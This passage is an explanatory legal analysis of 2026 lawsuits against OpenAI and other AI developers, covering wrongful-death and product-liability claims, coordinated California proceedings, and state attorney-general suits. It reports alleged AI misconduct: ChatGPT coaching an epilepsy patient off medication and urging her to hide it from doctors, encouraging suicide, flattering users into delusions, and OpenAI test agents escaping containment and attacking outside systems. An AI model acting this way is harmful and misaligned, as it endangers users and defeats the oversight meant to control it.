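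In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it didn't know about the danger. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, and then five students, a teacher and herself at the local secondary school. The first seven federal suits followed on 29 April. One complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025. Safety staff allegedly urged managers to tell the authorities, but the managers only closed the account, and she opened another.

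NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the account. His apology confirms that the company banned the account in June without reporting it, but doesn't establish that OpenAI had a legal duty to report it or that a report would have prevented the attack. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

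### Medical advice

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer at Amazon, had had epilepsy since she was 14. She died in February 2026, shortly after she stopped taking her seizure medication. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court in October.

They allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule, which no doctor had approved, for stopping the drug over about 25 days. It allegedly told her not to mention the reduction at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports these details from the complaint.

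The parents' main argument relies on OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under those rules, users can't override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance against giving regulated medical advice has less force. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. A court may or may not accept that the two safeguards are equally practical. A system that refused all questions about prescriptions would also turn away people who only wanted to understand a doctor's instructions.

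OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used GPT-4o, a model it has since discontinued. The company had not answered the complaint in court when IBTimes UK reported on the case. To win, her parents will have to show that the advice led her to stop the medication and that stopping it caused her death. Tests after her death allegedly put the drug at a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level, which supports the second point.

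In a similar case, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California in July, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lung, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, officially Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, puts similar suits from different counties before one judge. Without coordination, each family would have to question the same OpenAI employees and obtain the same documents, and judges might give conflicting answers to the same legal question. Each plaintiff still has a separate claim and must prove his or her own injury, and the judge can hold separate trials.

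The process began on 14 November 2025, when seven plaintiffs asked for their cases and the Raines' to be coordinated. All eight suits concerned GPT-4o and harm that occurred in or after April 2025. The lawyers estimated that preparing for trial would mean questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. His order covered twelve cases:

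- **Suicides:** *Raine* (Adam Raine, 16), *Lacey* (Amaurie Lacey, 17), *Shamblin* (Zane Shamblin, 23), *Enneking* (Joshua Enneking, whose age the petition gives as both 26 and 32) and *Fox* (Joseph Ceccanti, 48).
- **A killing by a user:** *First County Bank* (Suzanne Adams).
- **Delusions that the user survived:** *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Irwin*.
- **Cases added in late January:** *DeCruise* from San Diego, *Jacquez* from Alameda and *Gray* from Los Angeles.

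Four of the five suicide suits also allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and *Shamblin* adds an allegation of manslaughter. The families cite these laws to support claims for damages; they cannot bring criminal charges. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cautions that the petition is a partisan account.

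Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases. The extra case was probably *Knowlton*, which Murphy left out because its lawyers had not shown that they gave proper notice.

OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before any of the others, so they had the most to lose from a delay. Murphy's order paused every case and barred motions over evidence and challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over. The order made OpenAI's earlier request for a pause unnecessary.

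Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. On 4 August he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, and warned that he would replace them if they failed to cooperate. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

In May Paul Hebert, the founder of a support group for people harmed by AI, filed a related case that alleges psychological harm. He says OpenAI didn't respond to four notifications about suicide that he sent in 2025, Tech Observer reports. In June a Canadian mother sued in California state court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four complaints in October, on top of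 a dozen earlier ones. These four included the Habib, Hill and Works suits. On 1 December KQED described the Habibs as part of the wider litigation.

The rulings so far have dealt with how to organise the cases. As of early December 2026, no trial date appears to have been set, and no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable. One of the first major disputes will probably be over whether ChatGPT is a product, since OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Schulman's ruling on this could help or hurt all 33 plaintiffs at once, although the losing side could appeal. If the cases had not been coordinated, OpenAI would have had to win that argument before several judges.

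### A suit to stop development before anyone is hurt

On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to act before a catastrophe occurs by ordering the companies to stop developing their most dangerous systems until they can control them safely, according to Mediafax's *Google, OpenAI și alte trei companii AI, date în judecată*, which cites Reuters.

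The groups cite incidents in which AI agents allegedly entered private computer systems and government databases without permission. They also cite warnings from industry leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs under that law must generally show that they have lost money or property, which may be difficult when the main harm they fear has not happened. Meta declined to comment, and the court had not ruled on the request when Mediafax reported on the suit.

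## What must a family prove, and what defences does the chatbot's maker have?

A family that sues over a death linked to a chatbot must prove that the developer owed a duty, that it was careless or sold a defective product, that this caused the death, and that the law compensates the resulting loss. Each must be shown to be more likely true than not. The developer can win by defeating any one of these points, or by persuading the court that federal law or the Constitution bars the claim.

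| | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | The developer had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm | A commercial seller answers for defects in its products |
| **Breach or defect** | The developer was careless | The design was defective or a warning was missing, however careful the developer was |
| **Causation** | The carelessness caused the death | The defect caused the death |
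| **Damage** | A loss that the law compensates | Same |
| **Must the chatbot be a product?** | No | Yes |

Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed most of these points in the Setzer case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). She applied Florida law, and Megan Garcia had not yet had to prove her allegations.

### A duty to the user

Character.AI argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell Setzer and therefore owed him no duty. Florida courts don't usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son but argued that its control over the app was enough. She cited no authority for this, and Conway did not rely on the argument.

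Conway found a duty on broader grounds. In Florida, anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm and can control that risk must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers before they released the app. Google employees, for example, had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. If the defendants did know, releasing the app to the public was enough to create a duty.

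California also starts from a general duty of reasonable care, though its judges can make exceptions on policy grounds. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee people relying on ChatGPT for medical advice. IBTimes UK reports that, by OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people ask the chatbot about health and wellness every week.

### A duty to the user's victims

People attacked by a chatbot user have a harder case, because American law rarely requires anyone to prevent a stranger's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who should realise that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

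OpenAI relies on the general rule to deny any duty to warn in the Florida State University cases, according to Law360. Field (2026) reports that in October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information.

Vandana Joshi's argument is about design as well as warnings. Her complaint says ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). She could also use the Florida rule that Conway applied, because a chatbot that helps plan a shooting creates a foreseeable risk to bystanders.

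The suit also includes a negligent entrustment claim, which National Law Review calls novel. Such claims usually apply when someone hands a dangerous object, such as a car or a gun, to a person they should know is likely to misuse it. It is hard to tell what OpenAI knew if its software had processed the conversations but no employee had read them. This is less of a problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who allege that safety staff discussed the killer's account months before the attack.

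A duty to report every suspicious conversation would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The police would receive 99 correct warnings and about 100,000 false ones. Human review could remove many of the false alarms, so a duty that begins when trained staff conclude that someone is dangerous would be more workable and closer to *Tarasoff*.

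### Is a chatbot a product?

Courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to language models, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Character.AI argued in its motion to dismiss, excerpted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), that product liability law does not apply to a service like its own. OpenAI took the same position in its October motion in Florida, saying that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one.

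Conway took a middle course. The legal standard that Florida follows gives physical examples of products, such as a car and a water heater, but doesn't define the term. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected strict liability claims over the contents of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where the plaintiff claimed its design had distracted the driver who hit him.

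Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia alleged that the app was defectively designed because it did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. She also complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are content rather than design. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so they could still help to show how those defects hurt Sewell.

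California judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled in *Social Media Cases* (2023) that they were not products for product liability purposes, but she let negligence claims continue. The same year, a federal court in California allowed product liability claims over some of the platforms' features. If OpenAI convinces the San Francisco court that ChatGPT is not a product, it will defeat the strict liability claims but not necessarily the rest, because *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* also pleads defective design and failure to warn under negligence.

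Treating the app as a product also exposed Google to liability. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a component can be liable if it plays a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed the underlying technology and the computing power to run it. Conway allowed this claim to proceed at the pleading stage, along with a claim that Google knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing. She noted that Google had tailored its services to Character.AI, whereas an ordinary supplier offers everyone the same thing. Plaintiffs could try a similar argument against Microsoft, a defendant in the San Francisco cases.

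### An overly agreeable chatbot as a defective design

Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of "sycophantic design", meaning that it built a system that pleases users and so tells vulnerable people what they want to hear. Suppose a man tells a chatbot for several weeks that his relatives are poisoning him, and it agrees more firmly each time. California has two tests for deciding whether that agreeableness is a design defect, and the plaintiff can win under either.

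The consumer-expectation test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. The Raines say ChatGPT failed it. Jurors could probably decide from experience that people don't expect a homework assistant to confirm a delusion about poison. OpenAI could reply that the test suits simple products. In *Soule v. General Motors*, a 1994 case about a car, California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the design. Few jurors know how well a language model can handle weeks of conversation.

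The risk-benefit test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. The factors include how serious and how likely the harm is, whether a safer alternative was feasible, and what that alternative would cost or make worse. California's version is unusually favourable to plaintiffs because, once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

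In the poisoning example, the developer could have trained the model to question claims of persecution and added separate software to interrupt a conversation when a delusion persists. McGuireWoods (2025) lists comparable alternatives from the plaintiffs' complaints, including ending conversations about self-harm and stronger crisis escalation. Experts could test an alternative by running the same 500 conversations through both designs. If the original endorsed the delusion in 200 of them and the alternative in 20, with little loss of usefulness, the plaintiff would have good evidence of a defect. The developer would respond that a more sceptical chatbot might discourage people from seeking help when a relative really is hurting them.

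National Law Review notes that developers may say they can't trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, so there is nothing specific to redesign. This defence is weak against a claim about a general tendency, because developers can change a model's tendencies through training without knowing exactly how it produces each answer. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. The defence is stronger if the plaintiff blames a single sentence, since a better-trained model might also have produced it.

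Sometimes the proposed alternative is an older version of the same chatbot. Sam Nelson, 19, died in May 2025 after combining kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects), the prescription drug Xanax and alcohol. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use but started giving advice after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. In CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, his mother says the company had removed programming that could stop such conversations. If she is right, OpenAI can hardly argue that the safeguard was impractical. The company says that the version he used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

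Whether ChatGPT is a product may also affect what evidence jurors hear. California does not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, one day after Bowen Wan reportedly died. Her parents would have a better chance of using the removal as evidence in a strict liability claim than in a negligence claim.

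### OpenAI's own rules

Wan's parents argue that a safer design was feasible because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, limits copyrighted text more firmly than medical advice. IBTimes UK calls this the novel part of the case, but the Raines drew a similar comparison in 2025. They alleged that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The *Madison Askins Complaint* against OpenAI also mentions the company's model specifications and safety standards.

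The rules are useful evidence of which risks OpenAI had considered and which it ranked highest. But the limit on copyrighted text is probably easier to enforce than a limit on advice about drug doses. Software can compare an answer with a known book, but a question about reducing a dose could come from a nurse, a curious relative or a patient about to stop taking an essential drug. Courts also don't generally treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care. If they did, developers would have a reason to publish vaguer rules.

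Wan's parents also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law is sometimes enough to establish carelessness. Garcia used this doctrine in her suit, alleging that the characters' sexual role-play broke a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16. Conway let that claim continue because neither side had properly argued whether the conversations met the law's definition. Applying a medical licensing law to software would be harder to justify, since legislators wrote such laws for people.

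### Missing warnings

A seller can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases say OpenAI should have warned users that they could become psychologically dependent on ChatGPT.

A family must also show that a warning would have made a difference. In Garcia's case, the defendants said she had to allege that she normally read warnings or monitored her son's use of technology. Conway disagreed and ruled that it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. At trial, her claim would still have failed under Florida law if she had ignored an existing warning or already known the risk.

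A failure-to-warn claim is easier to prove for the parents of a child than for the relatives of an adult who lived alone. An adult's family has to show that the user would have heeded a warning, and someone who already believed a chatbot's account of a conspiracy might have ignored it.

### Causation

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, which normally means that the person would not have died without it. The chatbot does not have to be the only cause.

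OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death, relying on his statement to ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That history makes it more plausible that he would have died even without the chatbot. But the law protects unusually vulnerable people, and a defendant that makes an existing illness worse can be liable for the result. Conversation logs may show what the chatbot changed. If a user was about to confide in his mother and the chatbot talked him out of it, the causal link to his death is much stronger than if it only failed to end the conversation.

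Even if a chatbot contributed to a suicide, the developer can argue that the person's own decision broke the chain of causation. California's leading case, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), supports this defence. It makes a negligent defendant liable if its conduct caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person could still control the act. A developer could cite weeks of planning as a sign of control. The family would reply that suicide is the harm the missing safeguards should have prevented, so it can't excuse the developer for omitting them. Conway's ruling on duty did not settle this dispute, which may become one of the hardest in the San Francisco cases.

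The same issue arises when a user attacks somebody. A crime is less likely to break the chain of causation if the defendant should have foreseen it. Judge Seeborg's ruling in the Soelberg case suggests that each injury also needs its own proof. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence, Hindustan Times reports, so he will have to prove the plot himself, although to a lower standard than in a criminal court.

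OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and prohibited users from evading its safeguards. But in California, misuse is a defence to a product liability claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and teenagers often ignore terms of use. Minors can also cancel many of their contracts, and Garcia disavowed any agreement that Sewell had made with Character.AI.

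A user's conduct can still reduce the award. If a California jury set the damages at $5 million and assigned 40% of the fault to the user, the family would receive $3 million. A developer may therefore argue misuse even when that defence is unlikely to win the whole case.

Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system has not been able to defend itself under California law by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Nelson's parents cite this law in their complaint. A company can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault.

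### Which losses count

Damage is rarely in doubt when someone has died, though the parties may disagree about the amount. Damage is harder to prove when someone survives a delusion or becomes dependent on a chatbot. Mondaq's guide to defending such claims cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court dismissed gambling addiction claims because New York law requires physical injury for product liability. OpenAI could raise a similar objection against plaintiffs who say ChatGPT left them with psychosis, although other states' rules differ.

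A parent's own distress may not support a claim either. The only claim Conway dismissed on its merits was Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conversations were directed at Garcia's son when she was not present.

### Section 230 and text the system writes

Section 230 protects an online service from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It usually protects a forum's owner when a user posts instructions for self-harm, but if ChatGPT composes the instructions, no other user has provided them. The statute also treats anyone who is even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it.

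Developers could argue that a model's output is derived from other people's writing, because the model learned from their text. Mondaq (2026), in a commentary on the social media litigation, finds this argument difficult to sustain when the model writes something new rather than reproducing a particular source. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on Section 230. The same year, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it might not cover their systems' output. Neither comment is a ruling, and Conway's order did not decide the question.

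Some cases will be harder to decide, such as when a chatbot quotes a harmful web page word for word or role-plays a character that another user designed. Garcia alleged that user-made characters on Character.AI relied mostly on the company's own programming and training data. If so, the defence would be weaker for those characters too.

### What *Garcia* decided about free speech

The First Amendment is likely to matter more. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the many precedents behind Character.AI's free speech defence and the company's further claim that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

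Conway let the company invoke its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged a law against selling beer to young men. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, and Conway said it had failed to explain how they were similar.

Conway asked whether the output expressed anything, and drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 social media case. Barrett had wondered whether a platform's owner makes an expressive choice by letting an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that example and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage". She did not hold that chatbot output can never be speech, or that a jury could punish a company for any words its system produced.

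The free speech group FIRE criticised her reasoning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that a language model transmits its developer's expression because people make expressive decisions when they code, train and fine-tune it. This is a serious argument, but the more closely developers identify a chatbot's words with their own choices, the harder it becomes for them to say that somebody else supplied the words or that nobody could control them.

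A ruling that a chatbot's output is speech would not automatically end a family's case. In 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who pressured her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself, and rejected her First Amendment defence. Families suing over chatbots may find her case a closer comparison than cases about songs or films, since a chatbot also replies to one person and can learn that he is in danger. But prosecutors had to prove that Carter acted recklessly, whereas a strict liability claim doesn't require proof of fault.

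### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Plaintiffs can try to avoid both defences by arguing that a company designed its service badly, rather than that it is responsible for other people's posts. A young woman took this approach against Meta and YouTube and won a $6 million verdict in March 2026.

The case came from the same group of lawsuits in which Kuhl had ruled that the platforms were not products. In a July 2024 decision, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), the court recalled that several of the plaintiffs' negligence theories did not depend on the publishing of third-party content, although some of their allegations could be read as depending on it. So the plaintiff could reach a jury without winning the argument that the platforms were products.

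Meta and YouTube then asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and the judge refused on 9 June 2026. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". She had also repeatedly told the jury not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. On the First Amendment, she said that the Supreme Court had protected decisions about which posts to display, which she distinguished from liability for harm caused by a platform's design. Meta expects to win on appeal, and the ruling may be overturned.

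Chatbot plaintiffs have one clear advantage over the woman in that case, because developers can't easily blame another user for the words. Some of their complaints are also plainly about design. According to McGuireWoods, one family alleges that ChatGPT displayed a message offering to hand their son over to a human, but no handover took place. A jury could fault that feature without deciding whether any of the chatbot's opinions were acceptable.

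A chatbot's agreeableness is harder to separate from content than endless scrolling is. A jury can consider what endless scrolling does to a child without judging particular videos, but it can't tell whether a chatbot is too agreeable without reading what it said. OpenAI can therefore argue that a claim about sycophancy is really a claim about speech. Conway treated human mannerisms as a design choice, which helps the plaintiffs because those mannerisms also appear in a chatbot's words. An appeal court might still limit the design argument to features such as age checks, memory and automatic endings to dangerous conversations.

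### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly makes software a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. National governments have to write its rules into their own law. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't help families whose claims concern GPT-4o.

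A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage, which would help people who survive a chatbot-related delusion.

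Developers keep some defences. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. In most circumstances, a company can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. According to the directive's explanatory text, information is not a product, so European courts may have to decide, as Conway did, whether a family's complaint is about the software or its output.

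## What can a state attorney general win that a private plaintiff cannot?

A state attorney general can win civil penalties for each violation of a consumer-protection law. The office can also seek court orders and the surrender of profits without first finding an injured client. Private plaintiffs can get some of these remedies, but they must meet stricter requirements. By the end of November 2026, ten American states had sued OpenAI. Florida and eight others mainly allege that ChatGPT harms its users, while California's case is about people and companies that OpenAI's agents might attack.

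### The powers of the office

A family that sues a developer usually has to write its complaint from its own chat records and public information, because discovery comes after filing. An attorney general can demand documents first and then decide whether to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI more than six weeks before he sued it. If a company resists a subpoena, the state must ask a judge to enforce it.

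An attorney general also doesn't need a local victim for every example. Florida's complaint cites the death of Adam Raine, a Californian, to illustrate the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A company's terms of use often require private arbitration of disputes, but they generally don't bind a state that never agreed to them.

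The table compares the two kinds of plaintiff under the California laws that Bonta is using.

| | Attorney general | Private plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence before suing** | Subpoena | Usually only what is public or already in the plaintiff's hands |
| **Injury required** | None of the state's own | Lost money or property for unfair competition; a special injury for public nuisance |
| **Civil penalties** | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
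| **Orders to change conduct** | Yes | Yes, if the plaintiff has the required injury |
| **Profits** | Can seek all profits from the misconduct | Can recover only money or property the defendant took from the plaintiff |
| **Compensation for a death** | Not under the unfair-competition law | Yes, in a tort suit |

Suppose a company makes $10 million by advertising a safety feature that doesn't work, and one subscriber pays $240 for it. The subscriber can ask for the $240 back, while the attorney general can ask for the whole $10 million under a California law in force since 2024.

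The size of a penalty depends mostly on how the judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate was only $1,250 per violation, but the trial judge had found roughly 240,000 violations by counting the marketing materials the company circulated.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports, and he has named two OpenAI entities. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the maximum would be $400,000. It would be $5 billion if the judge counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californian users. Judges can set a lower rate, and they must consider how serious the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford.

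### California's case against OpenAI

California sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove the fraud part, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular customer relied on them. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. The complaint alleges that the company instead broke its own internal policies and kept testing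 despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

Bonta also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models during testing. OpenAI has a good reason to do this, since researchers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But removing the refusals makes containment during the test more important. Bonta's better evidence is that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

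The company's best defense may be that it never promised perfect containment. General assurances such as "we take safety seriously" are hard to prove false, but a specific promise of constant monitoring is easier to check against the company's records. That is one reason the state wants more of those records.

The second claim is public nuisance, which in California requires interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing puts anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer at risk. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he objects to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

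Much depends on how serious OpenAI's more than 80 reported losses of control were. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound comparable. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. Myrow reports that the state points to the intrusion into an Australian government health portal in June. Even if most of the 80 were minor, the count would help show that OpenAI should have expected agents to escape, as long as enough of the escapes happened before July.

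OpenAI could settle much of this by giving investigators a description of each incident. Bonta alleges that the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Now that the state has sued, the state can ask the judge to order fuller disclosure. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could achieve two things, a fuller account of what happened and an order to improve monitoring and safeguards.

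Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to identify agents that depart from its instructions. Those steps may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading. Reports from late November mentioned no ruling.

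### Why use an old law when California has SB 53?

The title page of Bonta's complaint lists only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision. He doesn't appear to have explained publicly why he didn't sue directly under SB 53, but the differences between the laws suggest several reasons.

If the state had sued over a missed report, it would have started by contradicting its own emergency office, which had already concluded that SB 53 didn't require a report.

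SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and lets the state penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its published safety framework. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies might support a claim under SB 53. But he would have to connect those policies to the framework, or connect the statements to a risk large enough to count as catastrophic, a threshold the older law doesn't have.

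A single violation of SB 53 can bring a penalty of $1 million, the same amount as 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law. But SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for orders to make testing safer or surrender profits, which are the main things Bonta wants. General consumer law would also be more likely to survive a federal statute that displaced state AI laws.

Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over most AI companies. California and Delaware oversee OpenAI's nonprofit parent because the company is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. WTOP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that the two states' attorneys general spent months reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plans. Bonta cleared the restructuring under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety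 and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by POLITICO. If OpenAI ignored that committee, the state might have a further claim.

### Florida and the eight states

Florida's suit of 1 June reads more like a private injury case. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer law. PPC Land reports that the defendants are five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. Because Florida pleads strict liability, it faces the same dispute that families face over whether ChatGPT is a product.

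One of Florida's deception claims should be unusually easy to check against company records. OpenAI and Altman said in 2023 that a team working on the control of superhuman AI would get 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The state alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, some of it on older and weaker chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Florida would still have to connect the broken promise to consumers, and probably few of them chose a chatbot because of how much computing power the company gave to this research.

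OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* reports that Florida wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without verified parental consent, and to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants civil penalties, as well as damages on behalf of the people of Florida. OpenAI responded that it keeps training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm dangerous conversations and direct people to real help (NBC Palm Springs, 2026).

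Analysts suggested at the time that other states could copy Florida's complaint. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts over similar concerns. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Sharing lawyers lets a small state take on a very rich defendant. California's complaint, by contrast, lists only Bonta and his own staff.

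The eight states mainly claim that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, especially to parents, while the chatbot encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They say the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ were part of the deception. They also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent on the chatbot, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

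The eight complaints differ in places. Montana uses its privacy law to challenge the data collection. All the states are concerned about agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, but Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count overlaps with California's case, so an Iowa judge could rule on the testing before a California judge does.

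### The Meta settlement as a model

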